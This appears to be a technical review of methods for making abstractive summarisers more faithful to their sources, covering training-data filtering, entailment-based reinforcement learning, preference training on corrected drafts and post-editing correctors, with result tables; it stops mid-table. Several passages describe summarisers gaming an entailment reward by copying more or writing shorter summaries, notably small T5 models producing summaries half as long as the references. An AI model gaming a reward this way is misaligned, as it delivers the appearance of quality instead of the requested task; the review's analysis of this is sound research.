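Five postgraduate students checked summaries of 500 test sentences. They judged 60.6% of the basic summariser's summaries correct, and 69.4% after the researchers added selective encoding, which filters the source vectors and does not involve entailment. Adding both entailment methods raised the figure to 74.2%. This gain of 4.8 points, or 24 summaries, is smaller than the gain from selective encoding and could partly be chance. The average entailment score rose from 0.57 to 0.71, close to the human-written references' score of 0.72.

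### Removing unsupported references from the training data

A score of 0.72 for the references suggests that many of them contain claims the source doesn't support. In *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation*, Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki (2020) asked three people to judge 1,000 Gigaword pairs. For only 70.3% of the pairs did at least two of the three find that the source sentence entailed the headline. The figure was 92.8% with the full article as the source, because Gigaword keeps only the first sentence of each article, which often lacks the evidence for the headline. In a Japanese collection that keeps three sentences, the figures were 61.4% and 94.2%.

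As with XSum, a summariser trained on such pairs learns to add details that the source does not contain. One system wrote that home sales rose "in november", although the source sentence did not mention a month and the article was from August.

Matsumaru and colleagues trained an entailment classifier on the human judgements and removed every article-headline pair it rejected from the summariser's training data. The classifier agreed with the human labels on 91.7% of unseen English pairs and 83.9% of unseen Japanese pairs. The filter kept 2.7 million of the 3.8 million English pairs and about half of the 1.7 million Japanese pairs. The researchers then generated new headlines for the removed articles to restore the original amount of data.

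| Measure | English, all pairs | English, filtered and refilled | Japanese, all pairs | Japanese, filtered and refilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines a person judged truthful | 77.1% | 85.3% | 89.9% | 92.7% |
| Headlines the classifier judged entailed | 85.8% | 93.6% | 90.3% | 96.3% |
| Headline words that also occur in the source | 75.4% | 79.9% | 89.1% | 90.7% |
| ROUGE-1 | 35.80 | 35.85 | 48.08 | 45.62 |

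The human judgements are better evidence than the entailment percentages, because the classifier that produced those percentages also selected the training data. But a single person judged only 109 headlines per system. The number of truthful headlines rose from 84 to 93 in English and from 98 to 101 in Japanese, and a gain of three could easily be chance.

Nan and colleagues filtered by entities instead, which requires no entailment classifier, only a program that recognises names. Their filter removed a third of the XSum pairs but only 321 of the 287,112 pairs in CNN/DailyMail.

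On XSum, the summariser gained entity precision without leaving out many more names. Its summaries included 80.3% of the entities in the references before filtering and 79.6% afterwards, while ROUGE-1 fell from 45.6 to 45.4. In one example, the original summariser wrote about police officers in Pembrokeshire, a county the article never mentions, and the retrained one placed them in Powys.

The entity filter misses the same errors as entity precision, so a reference that gave the Ruzhou death toll as 12 would pass. X-FACTOR, a later comparison of several methods on the same material, also includes data filtering.

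### Rewarding summaries that the source entails

Filtering improves the examples that a summariser imitates, while reinforcement learning, also used to train ASGARD, gives the summariser feedback on its own summaries through rewards. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) applied reinforcement learning to T5, an encoder-decoder model, after ordinary training on XSum. The largest summariser and the entailment classifier that supplied the reward each had 11 billion parameters.

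Added up over a whole summary y of article x, the reward is:

R(y) = (1 − α) log P(entailed | x, y) + α log [p₀(y | x) / p(y | x)]

Here p₀ is the summary's probability under the original summariser and p is its probability under the one being trained. The second term helps keep the new model from diverging too far from the original and losing its ability to summarise. The researchers tried α values of 0.1 and 0.2.

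With α = 0.1, a summary that has an entailment probability of 0.9 and has become ten times as probable as under the original model earns a reward of 0.9 × (−0.11) + 0.1 × (−2.30), or about −0.33. A summary with an entailment probability of 0.2 whose own probability has not changed earns 0.9 × (−1.61), or about −1.45. The first earns more, so training continues to favour it despite the penalty.

Roit and colleagues compared the result with ordinary training and with training on only the 60% of XSum pairs that the classifier accepted. Three people rated each summary of 100 test articles by answering yes-or-no questions.

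| Measure | Ordinary training | Filtered data | Reward, α = 0.2 | Reward, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: entailed | 63.9% | 74.5% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Raters: fully supported by the article | 27.3% | 31.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Raters: covers what is important | 61.6% | 61.3% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| Raters: concise | 35.0% | 34.3% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| Summary words that also occur in the article | 68.9% | 69.2% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
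| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 43.8 | 44.8 | 41.8 |

According to the raters, the reward with the weaker penalty doubled the share of fully supported summaries. Filtering raised it by only 4 points, which is within the margin of error. Nan and colleagues got a better result from filtering, but the two tests differ. Roit and colleagues kept all kinds of XSum articles in their test set and asked about every claim in a summary, not just its names.

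The raters were much stricter than the classifier, and many of the remaining errors involved entities. By majority vote, they judged 39 of the 100 summaries from the best system unsupported. In 28 of these, the problem was a small addition, usually a name, number, place or role that wasn't in the article. One summary called a man named Kevin O'Malley an ambassador, although the article did not give his job. The classifier had accepted most of these additions, so the reward could not train the summariser to avoid them.

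### Copying more and saying less

The main objection to all these methods is that a summariser can raise its entailment score by copying more or by saying less. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) tested the first possibility in *Faithful or Extractive?*. They sorted Gigaword's training pairs into four groups by how many of the headline's words came from the source, and trained a separate BART model on each group. They did nothing to make the models more faithful. Three annotators judged each model's summaries of 200 articles.

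| Training headlines | Summary words from the source | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second group | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third group | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |

More copying alone raised faithfulness by 17 points. Scores on automatic measures, including entailment and FactCC, also rose with copying, so a higher entailment score doesn't prove that a summariser has become better at rewording its source accurately.

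The four models serve as a baseline because a useful method should produce more faithful summaries than a model that copies equally often. Ladhak and colleagues tested a method that checks whether the source entails each grammatical link in a reference summary and skips the unsupported words during training. On Gigaword, 86.3% of its summaries were faithful, compared with 83.3% after ordinary training. But 78.2% of its words came from the source, and a straight line between the two nearest models in the table gives 87.5% faithfulness for that amount of copying. Copying could therefore explain the whole gain. On a collection of how-to articles, however, the method beat the baseline.

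The table also allows a rough check of how much copying contributed to the gains from the headline filter, which Matsumaru and colleagues tested on Gigaword too. Filtering and refilling raised the share of words taken from the source by 4.5 points. On the Gigaword curve, an increase of that size at that level corresponds to about one point of faithfulness, but human ratings rose by eight. Copying probably explains only a small part of that improvement, although the sample was small and the two studies used different models and judges.

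Li and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their entailment-trained model used fewer new words than the basic summariser, but more of its new words appeared in the reference, so it seems to have lost mainly words that didn't belong. They also found a summary that was entailed by its source but left out the point of the story, a taxi driver's honesty. The driver, in Queens, had said he never thought of keeping the diamond rings a passenger left in his trunk, and the model reduced this to rings "found in suitcase".

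The reinforcement-learning system relies more on saying less than on copying. The average run of copied words stayed very short, rising from 0.79 to 0.98 on the researchers' measure, but the summaries became 18% shorter. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases from the version with the stronger penalty in which the classifier changed its verdict during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27, the model had dropped a detail such as a time or place. In 13, it had made a detail more general, for example by changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth".

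The raters still thought that the shorter summaries covered the important content more often. But a summary can cover the important content and omit a place or date that some readers need, so the shorter summaries may have lost useful details. This matters for entity errors because deleting a wrong place makes a summary more faithful but doesn't tell the reader the right one.

Small models were more prone to exploiting the reward. Trained with the same settings as the larger models, a T5 with 220 million parameters wrote summaries half as long as the references. The penalty for drifting from the original model did not prevent this, perhaps because the small original model was poor at identifying summaries that were too short.

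### Penalising only the unsupported words

An entailment reward gives the whole summary a single score, even if only one name is wrong. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead uses labels for individual words and phrases. Four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters wrote 111,897 summaries of news articles and chat conversations, and GPT-4o marked the passages that the source did not support. It marked at least one passage in 17% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries by Llama 3.1 8B and in 64% of those by Llama 3.2 1B.

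The researchers compared three ways to train on these labels. Unlikelihood training uses the ordinary loss for summaries without a marked passage. For each marked token, it adds a different loss:

loss for a marked token = −ε log(1 − p)

Here p is the token's probability and ε is the weight given to bad examples. Before weighting, a marked token with a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 1.61, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 0.11. Once a token is improbable, lowering its probability further reduces the loss only slightly.

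Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary loss for marked tokens, so the loss is ε log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the token. This loss falls without limit as p approaches 0, which probably explains why the method worked only with a very small ε of 0.01. With a larger ε, the models could no longer write coherent text. Task vector negation trains one copy of the model on clean summaries and another on faulty ones, then adds the first copy's weight changes to the original model and subtracts a fraction of the second's.

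The baseline was a model fine-tuned only on the clean summaries, which is a form of data filtering, so the comparison measures what the bad examples add beyond filtering. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. SAMSum is the collection of chat conversations, and G-Eval is a consistency rating from 1 to 5 by GPT-4o.

| Collection | Score | Clean summaries only | Unlikelihood training | Task vector negation |
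|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | G-Eval | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.79 |
| CNN/DailyMail | AlignScore | 90.0 | 91.5 | 92.4 |
| SAMSum | G-Eval | 4.58 | 4.75 | 4.76 |
| SAMSum | AlignScore | 90.0 | 91.8 | 92.8 |
| XSum | G-Eval | 4.59 | 4.70 | 4.69 |
| XSum | AlignScore | 90.6 | 91.9 | 93.5 |

In one example, the method fixes a mistake about who did what. Robert offers to collect balloons for Pam and asks her to text him the shop's address. The baseline summary describes Robert as providing the address, while the model with unlikelihood training correctly describes him as asking for it.

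The gains are consistent but small. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and produced the G-Eval ratings, so AlignScore is a more independent check. The main objection is that a model penalised for unsupported words but not rewarded for completeness could well learn to write less. Huang, Yan and colleagues don't resolve this, because they report no human ratings and no figures for length or copying.

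### Turning corrected drafts into training pairs

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026) combines the two families by using a post-edit method to produce training data for the summariser. The summariser turns a hospital's notes on a patient's stay into a plain-language summary for the patient. The notes come from MIMIC-IV, a collection of real hospital records.

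The summariser first writes a draft, and a detector marks phrases that the notes may not support, such as a mention of a negative leg ultrasound when the notes contain no ultrasound. The researchers tried two detectors: MedCAT, which matches medical terms in both texts to standard vocabularies, and a language model with instructions based on clinical annotation guidelines. The summariser then receives the notes and the marked draft, with instructions to remove or correct whatever the notes don't support. The cycle repeats until the detector finds no more possible errors or the process reaches a fixed limit.

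Up to this point, the system is a corrector. The next step saves the original draft and the corrected version as a pair, with the corrected version as the preferred one. The researchers train the summariser on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For a preferred summary y₊ and a rejected summary y₋, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(β [log(p(y₊) / p₀(y₊)) − log(p(y₋) / p₀(y₋))])

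As before, p₀ is the probability under the model before this training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. At the start, p equals p₀ for both summaries, so the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the corrected version and halves that of the draft, the loss falls to 0.41 with β at 0.5. The trained model is less likely to mention the ultrasound, and it writes each summary in one pass, without a detector or a corrector.

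Clinicians who did not know which system had written each summary counted the errors and rated the quality from 1 to 5. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the best-performing detector for each method, and for GPT-5.

| System | Errors | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompt only | 36 | 3.55 | 4.08 |
| Llama, prompt only | 29 | 4.08 | 3.23 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on clinicians' summaries | 57 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
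| Llama, revision without a detector | 31 | 3.85 | 4.20 |
| Llama, revision with a detector | 22 | 4.13 | 3.95 |
| Llama, trained on corrected drafts | 15 | 4.40 | 3.90 |

Training on corrected drafts roughly halved the errors. Ordinary fine-tuning nearly doubled them, probably because clinicians draw on information beyond the notes in the collection. Training on XSum leads models to invent names for the same reason, since its summaries also contain information missing from the source.

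The reduction came entirely from fewer unsupported additions. Unsupported names, numbers, times and locations fell from 8 to 3, and unsupported conditions also fell from 8 to 3. Statements that contradicted the notes stayed at 8. Revising each draft with MedCAT reduced contradictions from 8 to 1 but left more errors overall (25). These counts are small, but the trained model seems to have learned to avoid unsupported additions without learning to avoid contradicting the notes.

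The higher relevance rating is evidence that the trained model did not simply say less. The revision instructions also told the model to add important information missing from the draft. However, they told it to prefer the exact terms in the notes, so the pairs may have taught it to copy. Seethakantha and colleagues do not report how much the summaries copied or how long they were. Without lengths, the comparison with GPT-5 is also hard to interpret, since a longer summary has more room for errors.

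Errors fell from 26 to 13 for one smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 15 to 13 for another, Gemma 3 4B. A single clinician counted the errors.

Preference pairs can also be made by damaging good summaries. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) replaced entities in reference summaries with false ones, added unsupported material and trained Qwen2.5 models to prefer the originals. For the model with 0.5 billion parameters, GPT-4o estimated that 73% of statements were supported after ordinary fine-tuning and 77% after preference training. False entities alone did not help, with 71% of statements supported. The gain appeared only when the rejected summaries also contained a small amount of unsupported material.

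Lakara and colleagues found that shorter summaries tended to score higher on faithfulness, so they also had GPT-4o rate completeness from 1 to 5. For the smallest model, this rating rose from 2.54 to 2.66, so its gain in faithfulness probably did not come from leaving out content. In the larger models, preference training had no measurable advantage in faithfulness over ordinary fine-tuning, as both methods reached 93% with 3 billion parameters and 96% with 7 billion.

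## Before-and-after experiments with correctors that rewrite a draft

A corrector edits a finished draft, so researchers can score the summary before and after the edit. Some correctors replace single entities, some rewrite the whole summary, and some delete whatever the source doesn't support.

### One draft, scored twice

The most informative experiments use drafts that people have already labelled as right or wrong. A judge then counts how many wrong drafts the corrector repaired and how many right ones it spoiled. Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, a the share of wrong drafts that the corrector repairs, and b the share of right drafts that it spoils. The share of correct summaries changes by:

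gain = a × e − b × (1 − e)

A corrector repairs as many drafts as it spoils when e = b / (a + b), where e is the share of drafts that are wrong, a is the share of wrong drafts it repairs, and b is the share of right drafts it spoils. Below that error rate, it spoils more drafts than it repairs. For example, if a corrector repairs 20% of wrong drafts and spoils 1% of right ones, the gain is zero when 4.8% of the drafts are wrong.

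Most studies rely on automatic scores, which cover thousands of summaries but don't distinguish errors the corrector fixed from errors it introduced. The scores can also stay the same when an error is fixed. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Reference Matters*, had people correct wrong summaries of conversations and then scored both versions. FactCC gave both versions the same score in more than 90% of the pairs. FactCC was trained on news articles, so it may respond better to corrections in news summaries.

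Gao and colleagues also object that a corrector could ignore the draft and write a different, more faithful summary. Its score would rise even though it had not corrected the errors one by one.

### Replacing entities with phrases from the source

SpanFact, which corrected the Ruzhou death toll, treats correction as a fill-in-the-blank exercise. In another example from Dong and colleagues, the article is about a complaint against St Clare's, a Catholic primary school in Birmingham, but the draft begins "a muslim school has been accused of breaching the equality act".

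A program first finds the entities in the draft. SpanFact blanks out "muslim" and passes the incomplete sentence and the article to BERT, a pretrained network that turns each token into a vector. It then selects a span, a run of consecutive tokens in the article, by predicting where the span starts and ends. For a token at position i with vector h_i, the start score and the start probability are:

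s_i = max(0, w · h_i + c)

P(start = i) = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The model learns w and c during training, along with a separate pair for the end of the span. It chooses the most probable start and end that are in the right order and fewer than 10 tokens apart.

For simplicity, suppose only three words in the article are candidates, with invented start scores of 3 for "catholic", 1 for "birmingham" and 0 for "primary". Their probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the end prediction is also "catholic", the draft now begins "a catholic school". The rest of the sentence stays the same, including the odd claim that the school itself refused to wear headscarves.

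Dong and colleagues made the training questions from human-written reference summaries. They blanked out entities and trained the model to find them in the article. If an entity occurred several times in the article, they used the occurrence in the sentence that most resembled the summary. If it didn't occur, the model learned to point to a special marker at the start of the input. When SpanFact points to this marker during correction, it keeps the draft's original entity.

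This rule avoids forced replacements, but it leaves an invented name in place whenever the article contains no substitute. A later fill-in-the-blank corrector, FactCloze, also checks whether the source can fill a blank. In *Improving Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) trained it using a cleaned collection of more faithful summaries.

SpanFact has two versions. One blanks out a single entity at a time and inserts each answer before moving on. When it chooses the number of dead in the Ruzhou draft, its input still includes "4 injured" and "central china". Such details help it choose, but any that are wrong can mislead it. The other version blanks out every entity at once and fills the gaps from left to right, taking into account the spans it has already chosen, so it should work better on drafts with many errors.

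The results fit that expectation. The table gives scores for drafts from two summarisers, Bottom-Up and BertSumAbs.

| Drafts | Score | Before | One at a time | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-Up, CNN/DailyMail | FactCC | 73.66 | 76.60 | 74.42 |
| Bottom-Up, CNN/DailyMail | Question answering | 70.58 | 74.15 | 72.78 |
| Bottom-Up, CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-1 | 41.24 | 41.13 | 41.04 |
| BertSumAbs, XSum | FactCC | 23.60 | 23.90 | 25.08 |
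| BertSumAbs, XSum | Question answering | 12.78 | 23.85 | 24.14 |
| BertSumAbs, XSum | ROUGE-1 | 37.78 | 36.44 | 36.24 |

On CNN/DailyMail, where drafts tend to have few errors, the one-at-a-time version did better, raising FactCC by 1.8 to 2.9 points for all four summarisers tested. An older corrector that regenerated the whole sentence slightly lowered both consistency scores on the Bottom-Up drafts and reduced ROUGE-1 by 1.5 points.

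Dong and colleagues also checked 508 machine-written sentences by hand, of which 62 were wrong and 446 right. The one-at-a-time version repaired 18 of the wrong sentences and spoiled 3 of the right ones, which raised the number of correct sentences from 446 (87.8%) to 461 (90.7%). The all-at-once version repaired 16 and spoiled 4.

At these rates, the one-at-a-time version would fix as many sentences as it spoiled if 2.3% of sentences were wrong. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the count of spoiled sentences leaves out cases where SpanFact shortened a full name to a surname or made a sentence less fluent. Crowd workers compared Bottom-Up drafts before and after one-at-a-time editing, and judged the edited version more accurate in 34% of cases, less accurate in 12% and equally accurate in the rest.

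### Why two scores disagree on XSum

On the XSum drafts, the question-answering score nearly doubled while FactCC barely changed, probably mainly because the question-answering score focuses on entities. If a draft names someone who isn't in the article, the answer from the article can't match the answer from the draft, and the question scores 0. After SpanFact inserts a name from the article, the two answers may match even if other parts of the sentence are unsupported.

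FactCC assigns a single label to each XSum summary. These summaries often have several unsupported details, so correcting one detail may not change the label. FactCC may also be unreliable on XSum because its standard training data come from CNN/DailyMail, and Zhu and colleagues found that it performs worse on a collection it wasn't trained on.

The question-answering score may overrate SpanFact. Both the corrector and the model that answers the questions start from BERT and learn from SQuAD, a collection of questions whose answers are marked in a passage, so they may choose the same span even when it is wrong. Even after editing, the score is only about 24 out of 100, so most of the answers still don't match.

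ROUGE-1 fell by 1.3 points on these drafts and by 0.1 on the Bottom-Up drafts. XSum's reference summaries contain many names that don't appear in the articles, so replacing such a name with one from the article can reduce the overlap with the reference.

### Regenerating the whole summary

A corrector that rewrites the summary can change verbs and clauses as well as entities. Training it requires pairs of wrong and corrected summaries. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*, created such pairs by adding errors to reference summaries from CNN/DailyMail. They replaced an entity, number or date with another of the same type from the article, or swapped one pronoun for another.

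For example, the reference summary of a report about illness on a cruise ship gives the number of sick passengers and crew members as 100. The damaged version gives 95, the number of sick passengers alone. The researchers trained BART to restore the original summary from the damaged one and the article. They damaged about 30% of the 287,227 training summaries and left the rest intact so that the model would also learn not to change correct drafts.

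FC, a corrector by Zhu and colleagues, uses a similar method with a different pretrained model. Its training data combine entity swaps with back-translation, which paraphrases a text by translating it into another language and back. The researchers generated 3 million pairs from CNN/DailyMail and 551,000 from XSum. FC changed 48.3% of the Bottom-Up drafts on CNN/DailyMail, and 94.4% of the changed drafts had at most three new tokens, in summaries that average 48 tokens. These edits raised the FactCC score by 1.4 points.

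The BART corrector did well on artificial errors. It restored 62% of 5,780 damaged summaries to the exact wording of the reference. It also altered 26% of the undamaged ones, although changes like adding a first name can be harmless.

The corrector repaired far less on real drafts. Cao, Dong and colleagues tested it on 503 machine-written summaries with human labels, of which 62 were wrong. It changed 19 of the wrong summaries and repaired 11, or 18% of the 62. It also made errors in 5 of the 441 correct summaries. Overall, the share of correct summaries rose from 87.7% to 88.9%.

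SpanFact repaired 18 wrong sentences in a nearly identical sample, also drawn from the test data published with FactCC. The comparison is rough because each team judged its own system.

At these rates, the BART corrector spoils as many drafts as it fixes when 6% of drafts are wrong. In the study by Ding and colleagues, annotators found about the same share of GPT-5's summary sentences unfaithful. The two rates come from very different drafts, but they suggest that a corrector of this kind would do little to improve the output of a strong current model.

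In one successful correction, the draft named Valerie Braham among the dead in the January 2015 attacks in Paris, and the corrector changed the name to Philippe Braham, her husband. The corrector failed to fix the claim that "147 people, including 142 students, are in critical condition" in a draft about an attack by al-Shabaab militants. According to the article, 147 people were killed and 19 were in critical condition. The corrector changed 147 to 19 but kept the phrase about the students, so the new sentence impossibly counts 142 students among 19 people. A proper repair would have removed that phrase.

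The corrector also introduced an error into a correct summary about the announcement of a new Dr. Seuss book. It replaced the author's name with the title of an earlier book mentioned in the article, "One Fish Two Fish Red Fish Blue Fish".

### The gap between artificial and real errors

These failures reflect the corrector's training data, in which each wrong summary differs from a correct one by a single swapped word or phrase. Replacing that word or phrase always restores the original, so during training the corrector never has to delete a phrase, reorganise a sentence or fix two related mistakes.

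Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, compared artificial errors with errors that people had found in machine-written summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, most of the real errors were about events and arose when a summariser shortened a sentence or merged two. For example, one summary placed two boys from Delaware in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in a hospital after a trip to the islands. The artificial data contained few such errors, and almost all of those came from swapped pronouns.

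On XSum, 60% of the errors in BART's summaries were extrinsic. An entity swap that draws on the article can't produce a name from outside it, so a corrector trained on such swaps sees no examples of invented names being corrected. Also, if an XSum reference contains a name that the article lacks, an entity swap may replace it with a name from the article, and the corrector then learns to restore the unsupported name.

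Goyal and Durrett also trained error detectors on the artificial data and found that they performed poorly on real errors. Even detectors trained on human labels for XSum didn't transfer to CNN/DailyMail, because summarisers make different mistakes on the two collections.

A similar gap appears in recent work on human errors. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) tests whether language models can find the wrong words in a text. It scores them by F1, which combines the share of flagged words that are wrong with the share of wrong words that are flagged. The best score on artificial errors was 52%. On 147 errors from published corrections, the score was 16.9%. Finding some of these errors requires background knowledge that isn't in the text, so the test is harder than checking a summary against its source.

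One way to narrow the gap is to continue training on real errors. *CECOR* (2026) describes a corrector for individual claims that is trained first on artificial pairs, then on real false claims from fact-checking collections. The second stage needs no human-written corrections. It rewards the corrector for a version that agrees with the evidence, stays close to the original claim and reads well. The reward for closeness discourages the corrector from replacing the claim with an unrelated true one, the danger that Gao and colleagues describe.

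### Harder training examples

Another approach is to make the artificial errors more realistic. In *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization*, Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write the errors for FactEdit, a corrector based on BART.

They first trained a model to fill in missing subjects, objects and the relations between them in news articles, so the blanks included verbs as well as names. They then blanked out phrases in reference summaries and had the model propose replacements. Because they assumed that its top suggestions were likely to be true, they used those ranked roughly 5th to 15th, which tend to be plausible but false. In a check of 500 such examples, more than 90% were wrong.

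This method produced about 1.2 million damaged summaries for CNN/DailyMail and 724,000 for XSum. FactEdit corrects one sentence at a time. Along with that sentence, it receives the rest of the summary, which helps with pronouns, and the article passages that share the most words with the sentence.

The researchers compared it with a corrector trained on entity swaps using the method of Cao, Dong and colleagues. Besides FactCC, they used DAE, a classifier that checks whether the source supports each grammatical link between words in the summary. The table shows the results for BART's drafts on the full test sets.

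| Collection | Score | Before | Trained on entity swaps | FactEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | FactCC | 75.78 | 49.98 | 75.49 |
| CNN/DailyMail | DAE | 74.85 | 74.83 | 75.71 |
| XSum | FactCC | 21.93 | 7.01 | 23.91 |
| XSum | DAE | 20.03 | 20.03 | 20.13 |

FactEdit's gains are small, and on CNN/DailyMail its FactCC score fell slightly. It often rewrites correct summaries, so the researchers also tried editing only the drafts that FactCC rejects. This raised the FactCC score to 76.03, but the gain is weak evidence because the same classifier both selected the drafts and scored the results.

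The FactCC scores of the corrector trained on swaps are hard to interpret. They fell 26 points on CNN/DailyMail, which suggests serious damage, but DAE scores hardly changed, and the manual check by Cao, Dong and colleagues found a small improvement. Part of the drop may come from FactCC's sensitivity to this corrector's wording.

The paper's main claim is much stronger. It reports an average gain in DAE of about 11 points on CNN/DailyMail and 31 on XSum. These figures come from FRANK, a collection of 2,250 summaries by nine summarisers, most of them older than BART. On XSum, the DAE score for one summariser rose from 5.71 to 40.00. The CNN/DailyMail average appears to leave out a pointer-generator whose score fell from 93.14 to 90.86. With that summariser included, the average gain is 8.3 points, and more than half of it comes from the weakest of the five summarisers.

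Weak summarisers leave more to correct, but the gains must also depend on something else, because BART's drafts gained 9 points on FRANK and less than 1 on the full CNN/DailyMail test set. Balachandran and colleagues do not explain the difference. In their human evaluation of only 20 summaries, two annotators rated FactEdit's versions 3.33 out of 5 for factuality, against 3.10 for those of the corrector trained on swaps. The annotators did not rate the unedited drafts.

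FactEdit worked best on wrong entities and verbs, where it raised the share of summaries that DAE accepted by about 8 points on CNN/DailyMail and 13 on XSum. For content that the article neither confirms nor denies, the gain on XSum was only about 2 points.

### Deleting names that the source does not contain

When the right entity isn't in the source, a corrector can only remove the wrong one. *Improving Factual Consistency in Summarization with Compression-Based Post-Editing* (Fabbri, Choubey and colleagues, 2022) presents CompEdit, which removes such entities and keeps the sentence grammatical.

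In one example, the draft reports that Wall Street closed lower on the last trading day of 2015 and that oil had languished at $28 a barrel for much of the year. The article mentions a price of $37.60 but never $28. A corrector that swaps entities found no suitable replacement and changed nothing. Another used a rule to delete the erroneous words and left prices that "languished at a for much of the year". A third rewrote the sentence with $37.60, although the article gives that price only for one day. CompEdit removed the price and produced "Wall Street markets closed lower as oil prices languished for much of the year", but it also removed the date, which was probably correct.

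CompEdit learns from long sentences paired with shorter versions. The researchers first trained a model to do the reverse, turning a short sentence and a list of entities into a longer sentence that contains those entities. They used this model to insert one to three extra entities into reference summaries. CompEdit then learned to remove the extra entities, which the researchers had enclosed in markers. For this step, they used only references whose names all occur in the article.

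During correction, a program puts the same markers around every entity in the draft that has no match in the source, so CompEdit itself doesn't detect which entities are wrong.

Fabbri and colleagues compared correctors on two news collections and six summarisation models. The table covers BART's drafts on XSum. The grammar column gives the percentage of summaries that a classifier labelled acceptable. ReDRESS was trained to undo swaps, deletions and shuffled text, and FactPegasus deletes words by rule. The SpanFact variant uses BART to fill the blanks, so it can insert words that are not in the article.

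| Corrector | Entity precision | DAE | ROUGE-1 | Grammar | Drafts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 82.8 | 45.2 | 98.8 | – |
| SpanFact variant | 62.0 | 82.9 | 45.1 | 98.8 | 41% |
| SpanFact variant, clean training data | 74.3 | 85.9 | 43.4 | 98.4 | 60% |
| ReDRESS | 75.4 | 88.5 | 43.3 | 98.8 | 62% |
| FactPegasus | 98.7 | 90.8 | 42.0 | 93.3 | 67% |
| CompEdit | 80.0 | 88.4 | 43.5 | 98.6 | 54% |
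| ReDRESS, then CompEdit | 85.1 | 90.6 | 42.3 | 98.7 | 73% |

Entity precision overstates how well CompEdit and FactPegasus work, because they delete exactly the names that the score counts as errors. The DAE scores, which are better evidence, also rose. FactPegasus has the highest faithfulness scores but clearly makes the grammar worse.

The SpanFact variant barely helped until the researchers trained it only on reference summaries without unsupported names. When trained on all of XSum's reference summaries, it had learned to fill blanks with names that weren't in the article. The original SpanFact might not fail in the same way, because it can only choose phrases from the source.

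CompEdit's ROUGE-1 score is lower because the references contain unsupported entities. When the researchers removed those entities from the references, the score was 43.6 both before and after editing. They also retrained BART on clean references alone. Its entity precision was 80.4, about the same as CompEdit's, but its ordinary ROUGE-1 score fell further, to 41.1.

The pattern held for other summarisers on XSum. CompEdit raised entity precision by 17 to 36 points, with the largest gain on Bottom-Up's drafts. On CNN/DailyMail, there were few wrong entities to remove, and CompEdit raised BART's entity precision from 98.5 to 99.1.

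Deletion can also remove correct information. A draft about a man held hostage in Syria "for more than three years" lost that phrase because the article doesn't contain it. According to the article, he was abducted in 2012, so the phrase was probably true. ReDRESS changed the same draft differently, writing that Czech authorities had freed him, while the article reports only that the Czech government helped to secure his release.

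The combination of ReDRESS and CompEdit did best in a human check on 503 labelled CNN/DailyMail summaries, raising the number of correct ones from 441 to 473. The BART corrector reached 447, and RFEC, a faster system that Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) describe in *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval*, reached 446. The set had the same numbers of correct and incorrect summaries as the test by Cao, Dong and colleagues.

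Almost all of that improvement came from ReDRESS, since CompEdit changed only 2.5% of the edited summaries. Fabbri and colleagues report totals without separating repaired summaries from ones the editing made worse, and they don't report how much of each draft's content the rewriting kept.

### Pruning parts of a sentence

In *Improving Factual Consistency in Abstractive Summarization with Sentence Structure Pruning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found no recognisable entity in 22.5% of the wrong sentences in FRANK. Their method removes phrases and clauses, whether or not they contain an entity.

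A parser turns the summary into a tree in which each word depends on another. A modifier forms a branch that the method can cut without disturbing the rest of the sentence. The method tries branches one at a time, considering only the 20 grammatical types whose removal rarely breaks a sentence. A classifier then rejects any shortened version that is ungrammatical. The method keeps a cut only if the shortened version does better than the current one on all five consistency scores, which include FactCC and DAE.

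In one draft, a museum in County Durham had received an art collection "worth more than 100,000". The article doesn't give the collection's value, so no entity from the article could correct the phrase. Pruning removed the phrase but left the wrong museum, which a replacement method then changed to the Victoria and Albert Museum.

On the XSum part of FRANK, pruning raised the average FactCC score from 0.21 to 0.27, while ROUGE-1 fell from 0.29 to 0.28. The FactCC gain is partly circular, because FactCC is one of the scores used to choose the cuts. Prepositional phrases, many of which give a place or time, made up 43% of the deleted material.

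### Errors within reach of each kind of edit

Hu and colleagues also tested how much each kind of edit could fix when people made it. They corrected 100 wrong summaries from the XSum part of FRANK by replacing entities, pruning, or both. English experts then judged the edits that automatic correctors had made to the same summaries.

| Method | Improved, including full repairs | Fully repaired |
|---|---|---|
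| Replacement by hand | 47 | 21 |
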